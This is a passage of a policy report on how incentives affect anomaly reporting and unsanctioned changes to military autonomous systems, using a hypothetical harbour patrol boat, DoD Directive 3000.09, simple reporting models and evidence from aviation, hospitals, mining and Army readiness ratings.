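# How organisational incentives affect oversight and incident reporting for military autonomous systems

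## Autonomy changes, anomalies and the path of a report

Armed forces use drones, boats and ground vehicles that do part of their work without a person steering them. Autonomy here means behaviour that a system's software produces from its sensors and settings without a fresh human command. A system may be autonomous in some functions and not in others. A drone may hold its height and fly itself home when it loses its radio link, but still need an operator to choose what it follows or attacks. There is no settled threshold for calling a system "autonomous". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon that is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For the question of who alters these systems and who reports on them, the change made to a system matters more than whether the system is called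 autonomous.

An autonomy change is any change to software, settings, sensors or permitted operating area that alters what a system does without a human command. Suppose an uncrewed boat patrols a harbour approach and uses a camera to identify other vessels. A technician loads a new recognition model, the software that sorts camera images into kinds of object, and the boat now turns towards small wooden craft that it used to pass. Widening the area in which the boat may operate is also an autonomy change, even if the code stays the same, because the boat now meets ferries it did not meet before. A change made by the unit that uses the boat is a field modification, which may be proper, since commanders can hold delegated authority to modify drones. It is an unsanctioned change if someone makes or uses it without the approval that the rules in force require.

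An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the specification or from what operators expected, whether or not harm follows. On Thursday at dusk the boat leaves its track, heads for a channel buoy, stops thirty metres short and goes back. If a kayaker had to paddle out of its way, the anomaly is also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the boat struck the kayak, the US military would call the event a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes damage or injury, which investigators classify by cost and severity. Not every near miss involves an anomaly, because an operator can steer a boat that is working as designed into one, and a system can behave anomalously for months without endangering anyone.

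Most public documents on such systems are American, and most set out rules, so they show what people are required to do but seldom what happens in practice. British and Ukrainian forces have different offices and rules, but there too a report starts with a person who notices something and, if it gets that far, ends with a person who can change the machine.

### Who answers for what

| Actor | What they answer for |
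|---|---|
| Operator | Running the system on a given task, within its limits and orders |
| Maintainer | The condition of the system, including repairs and often software loads |
| Unit commander | The mission, the people and the equipment |
| Safety officer | Advising the commander on hazards and handling safety reports |
| Programme office | Buying the system, and its cost, schedule and performance |
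| Contractor | Building the system and often updating it, under a contract with the programme office |
| Independent tester | Operational tests: trials by typical users in realistic conditions |
| Inspector general | Inquiries into complaints, waste and wrongdoing |
| Legislature | Law, money and scrutiny of the whole |

The operator, the maintainer and usually the safety officer work for the unit commander, while the contractor works for the programme office. A software fault therefore affects the unit, but fixing it falls to the programme office and its contractor, so a report has to pass from one organisation to the other.

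In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small central office will handle technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The army, navy and air force will still do most of the buying. The task force would therefore be testing systems that it is also responsible for deploying.

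### The stages of a report

To correct a fault, people must notice the event, recognise that a fault and not an operator's slip caused it, record it, report it up the chain, investigate it and make the fix. Some events are lost at each of these six stages, and the losses compound. If, purely for illustration, each stage lets through 80 per cent of events, only about 26 per cent (0.8⁶) end in a fix. A single bad stage can reduce the share further. If units record only one event in ten, at most one in ten can lead to a fix, however well the other stages work.

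People notice an anomaly only if they are watching at the time or go through the recording later. The harbour boat's detour lasts perhaps a minute, and an operator with five other boats on the screen may miss it. Autonomous behaviour also makes an anomaly harder to recognise than a stuck rudder, because what the boat does varies with light, waves and traffic, and its operators have only a loose idea of what to expect. The human's role is shifting as well. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even so, a person monitoring an action has to work out what should happen next, which they would roughly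 know if they had started it themselves.

Some military AI systems may have no one monitoring them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey does not show how common these answers would be across all of them. It also covers surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons. Still, it provides direct evidence on military AI, which is scarce.

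An operator who does see the turn may well wonder whether they caused it. A mistyped patrol boundary could explain it, but so could Monday's recognition model, low sun on the lens or interference with satellite navigation. A maintainer can often reproduce a mechanical fault on the bench, but when the crew runs the boat again at noon on Friday, it passes the buoy without turning. If the contractor has loaded another update in the meantime, the software the boat was running when it turned towards the buoy is no longer on board. The logs that could distinguish between the explanations, such as the record of what the recognition model took the buoy for, may be on the contractor's servers or in a format that the unit cannot open. An operator who cannot rule out their own mistake has very little to report, and may attribute the turn to the light.

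Two recent American measures address this problem only indirectly. Pentagon software rules in force since 8 September 2026 require development teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A human must also approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record helps an investigator trace where code came from, but it does not establish which version a particular boat was running on a particular day. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the federal government's knowledge and approval. But the government official who knows of a change may work in a programme office, and the operator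 may still learn of it from the way the boat behaves.

To report an event in writing, staff need a form, a few minutes and a reason to do it. If the unit's forms deal with damage and injury, they may have no obvious place to record a detour towards a buoy. Staff probably most often mention the event at the change of shift instead, or message the contractor's technician on the quay. The technician may even fix the fault that evening, but the event then goes unrecorded, and another unit with the same software has to discover the fault itself.

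A written report then goes to people who did not see the event. A safety officer may merge it with others, and a commander may close it as a local matter or send up a single line such as "deviation from track, no damage". Nobody at the programme office could tell from that line that a recognition model was involved. A report can also go up the chain of command without reaching the programme office, or reach the contractor but not the safety officer. Each office then knows only part of what happened and takes the problem to be minor.

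An investigation needs data, time and someone with the authority to open it. For an autonomous system, the data are the hardest of these to get. New recordings overwrite old ones, and the programme office may have bought the system without the right to its logs. Evidence about the operator is easier to get from orders, training records and witnesses. An investigator can therefore easily conclude that the cause was operator error, and the unit then retrains people without changing the software.

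The last step is the fix, which the programme office may have to pay for and the contractor may have to write. A workaround, such as keeping the boat away from buoys at dusk, is cheaper but works only until the crew rotates or the boat moves to another harbour. A proper repair to the recognition model is itself an autonomy change that can introduce new anomalies, so it should be tested.

### Directive 3000.09

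The main American rule on these matters is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023. The rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but the trade publication Breaking Defense judged that it imposed no major new limits on development.

The 2023 directive was due for replacement in 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the end of September the Department had still not published a new version, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an account of Washington Post reporting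 in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The 2023 text was therefore apparently still the public rule, though a later or unpublished revision could change any part of it. Drafts of the next defence act from the summer of 2026 would regulate autonomous weapons or order an update of the directive, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes their path through Congress as uncertain.

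The directive covers weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, so it does not apply to the harbour boat as long as the boat carries only cameras. This exclusion is awkward when software on an unarmed craft finds targets for a gun somewhere else. CSIS would treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

An armed version of the boat counts as semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets that an operator has selected. It is an autonomous weapon system if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. The directive's general standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment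 over the use of force". The primer explains that, under this standard, a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously, with no human in the loop.

Autonomous weapons need senior review before formal development and again before fielding, and three officials must approve each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Operator-supervised systems are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary may waive the review in cases of urgent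 military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers, which the AGORA database of AI laws lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make them "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. Both of the harbour boat's autonomy changes could qualify, the new recognition model as a change of algorithm and the wider patrol area as a change of environment. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". Its working group advises on whether a system needs review when a military service or agency asks, so the organisation that wants the change makes the first judgement. Regional and functional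 commanders must also ensure that nobody modifies or uses a weapon in a way that takes it out of the exempt categories without specific approval. An update that lets the armed boat choose its own targets when the radio link drops would take it out of those categories.

Changes too small for senior review still require testing. After a system passes its initial operational test, any further changes must be checked to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools where feasible. Testers look for new operating states, such as patrolling, following or waiting for an operator, and for changes to the table of permitted moves between states. If an update lets an autonomous boat go straight from patrolling to following, where it once had to wait for an operator, that change to the table may mean the whole system needs a new operational test. Much of this testing happens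 "as directed by" the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, so its extent depends on how much that office chooses to direct. The service that owns the system must also provide monitoring to detect changes in the system's design or surroundings that require more tests.

Separate orders can narrow the checks for particular equipment. A memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. It also directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A repeat review therefore depends on someone first deciding that a change is material.

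The 2023 directive does not require anyone to report an anomaly. Its definition of failure would suit such a duty well, because it covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function, from causes that include human error, software faults and jamming. An operator would not have to establish who was at fault before an event counted as a failure. Before a weapon is fielded, senior reviewers must also verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour observed in service, but the directive leaves it to other rules to determine how those observations reach the engineers. The White House memorandum of June 2026 does not establish a duty to report anomalies either. It defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analysing technical malfunctions, but the term does not appear again in its published text. It orders a policy on AI in national security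 systems with "reporting requirements", but does not specify which events those requirements should cover.

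## When reporting pays and when silence pays

Even if some rule other than Directive 3000.09 requires the harbour boat's crew to report the boat's detour towards the buoy, the crew can usually keep quiet because the event hurt nobody. Whether the crew reports it depends partly on what the crew stands to lose by reporting or by staying silent, and a simple model shows which of those losses matter most. There is little public evidence on how crews of autonomous systems make this choice. The evidence for the model comes mainly from air traffic controllers, nurses, copper miners and injured soldiers, whose situations differ from a boat crew's in ways that affect how well the model applies.

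### The reporting inequality

A report brings the crew some benefit B, chiefly the prospect that someone will repair the boat. It also has a cost C, made up of the time the form takes, the days the boat spends out of use and any blame that follows. Silence costs nothing unless the event surfaces in some other way. The chance of that is q, and the penalty for having hidden the event is P. Reporting is therefore worth B − C to the crew and silence is worth −qP, so the crew reports if

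B + qP > C.

The table uses invented numbers, in points of advantage or trouble to the crew. In the starting case, B is 2, q is 0.1, P is 30 and C is 10.

| Case | B + qP | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 | 10 | Silence |
| Automatic logs raise q to 0.5 | 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17 | 10 | Report |
| Protection from discipline cuts C to 3 | 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 | 3 | Report |
| The penalty for hiding doubles to 60 | 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 8 | 10 | Silence |
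| Faster repairs raise B to 6 | 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 9 | 10 | Silence |

Threats work badly when discovery is unlikely. With q at 0.1, this crew would report only if the penalty exceeded 80, but with the penalty at 30, it would report once q rose above about 0.27. A harsher penalty may also raise C, because people are more afraid to come forward to a commander known for severity. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and rail. They concluded that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering information.

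The inequality understates the expected loss from silence because it counts blame for the event only when the crew reports it, although the crew would also be blamed if the event surfaced later. If all 10 points of C were blame, the expected loss from silence would be 0.1 × (30 + 10) = 4 points instead of 3. The crew in the starting case would still stay silent, because reporting would lose them a net 8 points.

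B is easy to overlook because it depends on what other people do with the report. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public databases of AI incidents and submitted an incident to each. Both databases relied on volunteers and offered them no incentive. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in one database. These databases hold mostly press stories about civilian AI, so they are poor evidence about military crews, but they show how heavily a database can depend on a few reporters when reporters get nothing in return.

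### Controllers on their honour

American air traffic control in the early 1980s came close to the starting case in the table. After a strike in 1981, the government fired about three-quarters of the controllers. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then interviewed about 350 people at 51 facilities to find out how the remaining staff were coping. The board's 1983 letter, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, described error reporting as an "honor system". Controllers had to report themselves or a colleague, and the report would most likely lead to discipline.

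The investigators checked radar tracks and voice recordings and found several cases in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allowed, with no report on file. The facilities' computers held data that could have exposed such cases, but the investigators found no instance of anyone searching it for errors. Staff consulted the recordings only after someone had reported an error, to verify it for disciplinary purposes. In the model's terms, the recordings made reporting less attractive without making unreported errors any more likely to be discovered.

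The NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, to detect losses of separation automatically and to consider immunity for people who reported. The FAA had already been granting immunity since 1968 to people who reported near collisions in the air, because fear of enforcement had kept many incidents hidden, according to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969).

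The harbour boat's logs raise q only if someone reads them. If the recordings sit unread on a contractor's server, the crew are in much the same position as the controllers. Automatic detection would also be harder for the boat. A computer can flag every breach by controllers because they work to fixed separation distances, but no fixed distance defines an odd turn towards a buoy. Engineers would first have to specify what the boat should have done in those light and traffic conditions.

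### Changing the system without asking

A similar calculation applies to an unsanctioned change. Suppose the crew wants the new recognition model tonight, and approval takes three weeks. Let D be what asking would cost, including the wait, the paperwork and the risk of refusal. Let H be the loss that the crew itself expects to bear if the change goes wrong. Here q is the chance that someone discovers the change, and P is the penalty for making it without approval. The crew goes ahead without asking if

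D > qP + H.

With invented values of 6 for D, 0.1 for q, 30 for P and 1 for H, the crew compares 6 with 4 and loads the software without asking. A version check whenever the boat docks might raise q to 0.5, which would increase the right-hand side to 16 and lead the crew to ask first. A same-day approval desk that cuts D to 2 would also lead the crew to ask first, without added surveillance. The inequality leaves out the kayaker who might have to move out of the way, except to the extent that the crew cares about strangers.

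An unsanctioned software change also discourages crews from reporting later anomalies, because a report may expose the change. The crew whose logs raised q to 0.5 previously reported because 17 exceeded 10. If exposure of the change adds 20 points of trouble, C rises from 10 to 30. Anyone who discovered the hidden event would probably discover the change too, so the penalty for silence rises from 30 to 50. The crew now compares 2 + 0.5 × 50 = 27 with 30 and does not report. Boats with altered software may therefore produce the fewest reports, even though engineers know least about how those boats behave.

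### Strong rewards for the measured duty

The same crew and the programme office behind it must also divide their time between duties that superiors can measure and duties that they cannot. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) showed why strong rewards for measurable duties can damage performance of the others. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics of such schemes argue that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and clear speech, which the test does not measure.

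In a simple version of the argument, a worker spends t₁ hours on a measured task and t₂ hours on an unmeasured one, for a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured output. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, t₁ + t₂, and not on how they are divided. Since only the measured task earns a bonus, the worker gains by moving every hour to it whenever α is above zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for its own sake. Up to that limit, a worker on a fixed wage with no bonus does not mind how the hours are split and will follow the employer's instructions. They prove that if the job is worthless when its unmeasured part is wholly neglected, a fixed wage is better than any bonus on the measured part, even for a worker who does not mind financial risk.

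In a programme office, delivery is the duty that gets measured, since anyone can see whether twelve boats arrived by 1 June. An hour spent finding the cause of the turn towards the buoy may prevent a collision, but nobody can see that it did. Officers and civil servants do not earn a bonus per boat, so the model applies to them only if their promotion, appraisals and reputation depend on delivery in a similar way. Where they do, even conscientious staff will tend to leave anomalies until after the delivery date.

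Some evidence from business fits this account. The researchers Ozel and Caskey compared American injury records with company accounts. Firms that just met or slightly exceeded analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them or comfortably beat them, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?*. The researchers attributed the difference to heavier workloads and lower spending on training or preventive maintenance. Military programmes have milestones rather than profit forecasts, but they can narrowly meet or miss those too.

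The two duties conflict when they compete for the same hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when work on one task makes the other easier, the case for rewarding the measured task becomes stronger. Good logs, for example, help engineers both finish software on time and explain anomalies. A team that needs logs for debugging has a reason to keep them even if no one rewards safety. Tracing a rare fault that appears only at dusk is less likely to help the team meet its delivery date.

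Where the duties do compete, an employer can weaken the reward for delivery or restrict how staff pursue it. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. By that reasoning, staff whom the Department of Defense judges on deployment should not also decide whether a system has passed its tests. The planned joint task force for autonomous warfare is to handle both deployment and testing, but it could still assign them to separate staff with separate appraisals.

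Organisations can also measure and reward safety, but a site can lower its recorded injury rate either by preventing injuries or by not recording them, and not recording them usually costs less. Many employers have run programmes that reward supervisors and workers for lower injury rates, and *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) examined whether such programmes contribute to under-reporting.

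### Why report counts mislead

Suppose one drone unit has 100 anomalies in a year and reports 20 per cent of them, while another has 50 and reports 60 per cent. The first unit files 20 reports and the second 30. A headquarters that sees only the reports will conclude that the second unit has the bigger problem, although it has half as many anomalies. If it then sends an inspection team to the second unit, it adds to the burden of reporting for the crews that were more willing to do it.

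These percentages are invented, but real ones can differ as widely. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites earlier research in which 81 per cent of injuries went unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate and 47 per cent at those with a good one. Safety climate means how seriously staff believe their employer takes safety. At those rates, a site with a poor climate and 100 injuries would report 19, while a site with a good climate and 50 injuries would report 26 or 27.

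After the controllers' strike, the FAA misled itself and Congress by repeatedly citing a fall in reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, obtained the raw field reports for three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. Moore (1987) explains in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, that staff entered an event only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others never reached Washington.

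The agency later revised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original figures show a rise of under 5 per cent between the two years, and the revised figures show a rise of 24 per cent. The pilots had sent in the missing reports, but the office that was supposed to count them had not done so. A boat crew's report would go uncounted in the same way if the safety officer had no time to open a case.

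A rising count is just as hard to interpret. In 1985 the FAA began logging every report on receipt, and it recorded 777 near collisions that year. Yet Moore notes that the year's 24 mid-air collisions were the second-lowest total in 20 years. More air traffic, more willing pilots, better bookkeeping or worse flying could each have raised the number of reports. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs an independent estimate of how many events took place, such as one based on a sample of recordings that someone has checked in full.

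### Edmondson's hospital units

Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, ran into the same problem in a study published in 1996. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer drug errors. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she studied eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists completed a survey about their unit.

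Units whose staff rated their leaders more highly had more detected errors. The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and its rank correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception.

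Edmondson argued that well-led units revealed more of their errors, and another result supports this. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors that investigators knew of only from voluntary reports. For errors that also appeared in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If well-led units had instead made more errors, the correlation should have been about as strong for errors in the charts.

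The study covered only eight units, so a single unusual one could change a correlation substantially, and nearly half of the staff did not answer the survey. A direct score for willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which did not meet the paper's threshold for significance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors staff made from those investigators detected. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a unit is dangerous, but the data cannot show whether the open units were safer.

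The differences appeared between groups within the same hospital. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, in *Secret Errors Kill*, that they were specific to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended heavily on particular doctors and nurse managers. Many drone and boat crews are that size, so two crews under the same regulations may have quite different reporting habits. The hospital investigators could check what staff chose to tell them against charts, but investigators of a boat crew often have no such second source.

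### Production pressure and unreported injuries

Research on workplace injuries tests the model more directly, because people can say both what happened to them and what they reported. Probst and Graso (2013), in *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?*, surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. The miners averaged 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49, or about one in six. Those who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and reported fewer of them.

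If that pattern holds elsewhere, the unit under most pressure can have the most events and the fewest reports. The survey does not prove that pressure caused the underreporting, since miners who resent their employer may both feel more pressed and remember more accidents. Still, the result fits the model, because a crew that is behind schedule loses more by stopping to fill in a form, and a boat under investigation cannot go out on patrol.

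Employers make a similar calculation for the whole organisation. Many Korean workplaces avoid reporting injuries because they want to escape punishment and keep insurance costs down, according to *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*. Likewise, when an operator reports an anomaly and the unit commander closes it as a local matter, the commander may be protecting the unit.

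Some of the evidence comes from soldiers' reporting of their own injuries. Hollis, Gregory and Ricker (2026), in *Active duty service members' experiences navigating musculoskeletal health throughout their military careers*, cite estimates that 64 per cent of recruits' muscle and joint injuries, and half of those in operational units, are never reported to medical staff. *Models to predict injury, physical fitness failure and attrition in recruit training* instead gives 64 per cent as the share of injured US Army trainees who had some symptoms they did not report. This is a weaker claim, because those trainees may have reported other injuries. The most common reasons for not reporting included wanting to graduate on time and wanting to avoid a "profile", a medical note that limits what a soldier may do.

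Hollis and colleagues also interviewed 60 serving members of the US forces. They said they feared for their careers and did not want to seem weak or burden their unit. One described people in busy units who hid problems to avoid losing their flying status. Nearly two-thirds of them worked in health care and only two people worked in engineering or maintenance, so the study shows which motives exist in the forces but not how common they are among people who run machines.

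The injury figures cannot be used to estimate how many anomalies go unreported, because crews have both less reason to report an anomaly and less to fear from reporting it. A soldier who hides a knee injury suffers the harm personally, whereas an unreported software fault may harm another crew months later. But a report about the boat's recognition model need not take the operator off duty or end anyone's flying career. The figures do establish that people in uniform withhold safety information on a large scale when they expect disclosure to harm them.

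### Habit, loyalty, duty and not noticing

Few crews calculate before deciding whether to report. If the boat has twitched towards buoys every evening for a month, the crew may no longer regard it as an event. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research in which some workers had not reported pain because they thought it an ordinary consequence of work or ageing, and others because they had seen managers fail to respond to earlier reports. The model can account for the second group, who had learned from experience that B was low, but it is less useful for explaining the first, who were not weighing up whether to report at all.

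Habit also slows the response to new rules. In October 1982 the FAA sent every air traffic facility a notice promoting a confidential reporting scheme run by NASA. The NTSB later found that many controllers still did not know of the scheme or did not use it, and that many facilities did not have the forms readily available. A new protection from discipline cannot make crews more willing to report if they have never heard of it.

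Loyalty can discourage or encourage reporting. An operator may stay silent to protect a colleague who loaded the wrong software, even if the rules give that colleague immunity, because immunity cannot guarantee that the rest of the crew will forgive the report. The same operator may report a fault out of loyalty to another crew that is about to take the boat out.

Professional duty explains why people report when the inequality favours silence. The copper miners reported some of their accidents, and some of them may have done so because they thought it right. One could count a sense of duty as part of B and loyalty to colleagues as part of C, but with enough such additions the model would fit any behaviour and predict nothing. The model is more useful for predicting how reporting changes. If a crew's sense of duty stays the same while someone starts to read the logs, or commanders stop punishing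 people who report, the number of reports should rise. The evidence from controllers, nurses and miners is consistent with that prediction, though none of it comes from an experiment that changed only q or C.

The model does not cover failure to notice a problem, and no incentive can make a crew report an anomaly it missed. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Injuries During Army Basic Military Training*, recruits repeatedly marked a part of the body on a questionnaire but did not record an injury there, possibly because they did not consider the problem an injury.

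Reviewing logs can reveal such anomalies, which protection from discipline cannot do. But the log shows only that the boat turned and that nobody reported it, so a commander cannot easily tell whether the crew hid the event or missed it. If the commander punishes crews in either case, operators may report every wobble to protect themselves, and the safety officer will have to find the recognition fault among hundreds of trivial reports.

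## Readiness ratings and what they leave out

A commander who learns that the harbour boat turned towards a buoy has to decide whether to keep it in service. In the US forces, that decision can also change the unit's readiness rating, its formal report of whether its people, equipment and training are fit for its mission. The rules for these ratings are public but were not written with autonomous systems in mind, so any account of how such a system's errors affect a rating is mostly inference from those rules. There is better evidence on how officers treat the figures they have to report, but it comes from training records, trucks and crewed aircraft.

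### How the Army builds a rating

US law requires the defence secretary to maintain a uniform system that measures the forces' ability to carry out national strategy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law lists what to measure but does not prescribe the metrics. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010) sets out the metrics that one service uses. The Army issued a new edition in August 2022, so some of the thresholds below may have changed.

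A unit rates itself in four areas, each on a scale from 1 (best) to 4. For people, it compares the numbers of available soldiers, soldiers qualified in their jobs and soldiers in senior ranks with the numbers its official structure requires. For equipment on hand, it counts what it holds or could have within 72 hours, whether or not the equipment works. A rush to deliver drones would therefore raise this figure no matter how the drones behaved. For equipment condition, it calculates the share of its reportable equipment that is "fully mission capable". Level 1 requires at least 90 per cent, level 2 at least 70 per cent and level 3 at least 60 per cent.

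Training involves more judgement. The commander marks each of the unit's essential tasks as trained, needing practice or untrained, which score 3, 2 and 1 points, and software turns the total into a percentage of the maximum. The commander's judgement of a single task can change the result by two levels. Suppose a unit has five tasks and four of them are trained. If the fifth needs practice, the unit scores 14 out of 15, or 93 per cent, which is level 1. If the fifth is untrained, the unit scores 13 out of 15, or 87 per cent, which would also be level 1, but a single untrained task limits the unit to level 3.

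The unit's overall level is the worst of the four. A commander may not change the level computed for any one area, but may raise or lower the overall level to match their own assessment if they give written reasons. In battalions and smaller units, commanders can move it by one level on their own authority. A change of two levels needs approval from a colonel or an equivalent civilian, and a change of three needs approval from Army headquarters. Commanders also judge, without a formula, whether the unit can perform each essential task, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no". A "no" for any task makes the overall answer "no".

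The commander is solely responsible for the report's accuracy. In a Marine unit, the personnel, operations and logistics staff collect the data and the commander signs the report, according to the Semper Admin Portal's *Deployments Exercises Operations*. Army units on active duty report as of the 15th of each month, and must send another report within 24 hours if any level changes. Superiors may add comments but may not change the levels, except to correct calculation or administrative errors. The reports then go through Army headquarters to the Joint Staff and the defence secretary's office.

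### A grounded boat and a patched one

Suppose an Army company has ten of the harbour boats and no other reportable equipment. One boat is waiting for an engine, and the company is at level 1 in the other three areas. The table applies the 2010 thresholds to different numbers of working boats.

| Boats fully mission capable | Equipment condition | Best overall level the commander can report alone | Best level with a colonel's approval |
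|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 of 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A broken engine takes one boat out of service, but all ten boats run the same recognition model. If the commander grounds them all until someone explains the turn towards the buoy, equipment condition falls from level 1 to level 4, and the company must submit a new report within 24 hours. If the boats stay in service, the levels do not change and no report is due. Army headquarters may learn of a cautious response within a day, but the rating does not record the anomaly that prompted it.

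A boat's technical manual determines whether the commander has to count it as unready when its autonomous steering goes wrong. Under the Army regulation, equipment is ready if it meets the standard in its manual, which has a column headed "not ready if" beside each of the operator's checks. If that column covers a dead engine and a leaking hull but not how the boat steers itself, a boat that steers towards buoys still counts as fully mission capable. The column's role in the rating is documented, but the omission of such behaviour from manuals for autonomous craft is an inference that may be wrong for some systems.

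The effect of ratings on unsanctioned changes is also inferred. An approved repair to the recognition model might take three weeks. Reloading last month's model without approval might take an evening, and would let the commander report nine boats out of ten as ready again. The rating therefore gives the commander another reason not to wait for permission. No published case appears to exist of a unit altering autonomy software to protect its rating, so this example shows only that the motive can exist.

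In some units the motive would be weak or absent. Only equipment on the Army's list of reportable items counts towards the equipment condition rating, so a cheap drone that the unit treats as a consumable may never affect it. A unit can report the condition of its equipment as unmeasured if a civilian contractor maintains it and the unit cannot determine its state. That exception could cover many autonomous systems. The commander would then have less to lose by grounding them, but the rating would contain even less information about how they behave.

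A commander who wants to disclose the problem can lower the overall level, answer "no" for the patrol task or describe the boat's behaviour in the written comments. For major weapon systems, Congress also requires measures of reliability and of a system's assessed ability to perform its function, according to the Congressional Research Service. A boat that abandons its patrol to inspect buoys should score badly on the second measure, but only if someone assesses how well it patrols and not just whether it starts and floats.

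### What a low rating brings

In principle, commanders benefit from reporting readiness candidly. The U.S. Army uses the reports to decide which units get soldiers and equipment, and senior staff read the comments for urgent problems. The regulation states that the report "is not a performance report card" and forbids anyone to mask or exaggerate a deficiency. It also states that many units will be only partly ready during planned periods, and that commanders are not expected to report a higher level than their unit's resources allow.

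That bargain works better for a shortage of engines than for a software fault. Army resource managers can send the company an engine, but only the programme office and its contractor can repair the recognition model, and neither routinely receives the monthly report. The commander of a grounded boat company would therefore accept a low rating in exchange for attention from people who mostly cannot fix the fault.

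The rules forbid using ratings as a report card, but ambitious commanders know that the superiors who see their ratings also write their appraisals. It is hard for outsiders to establish how far this distorts the ratings because the reports are secret, but some officers have described what they did.

### "Lying to Ourselves"

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, studied what Army officers do when they cannot meet every requirement and cannot admit it. Both are retired Army officers who taught or did research at the US Army War College. They held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians. The officers included captains (a few of them Marines) at two training posts, majors at a third, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders at the college.

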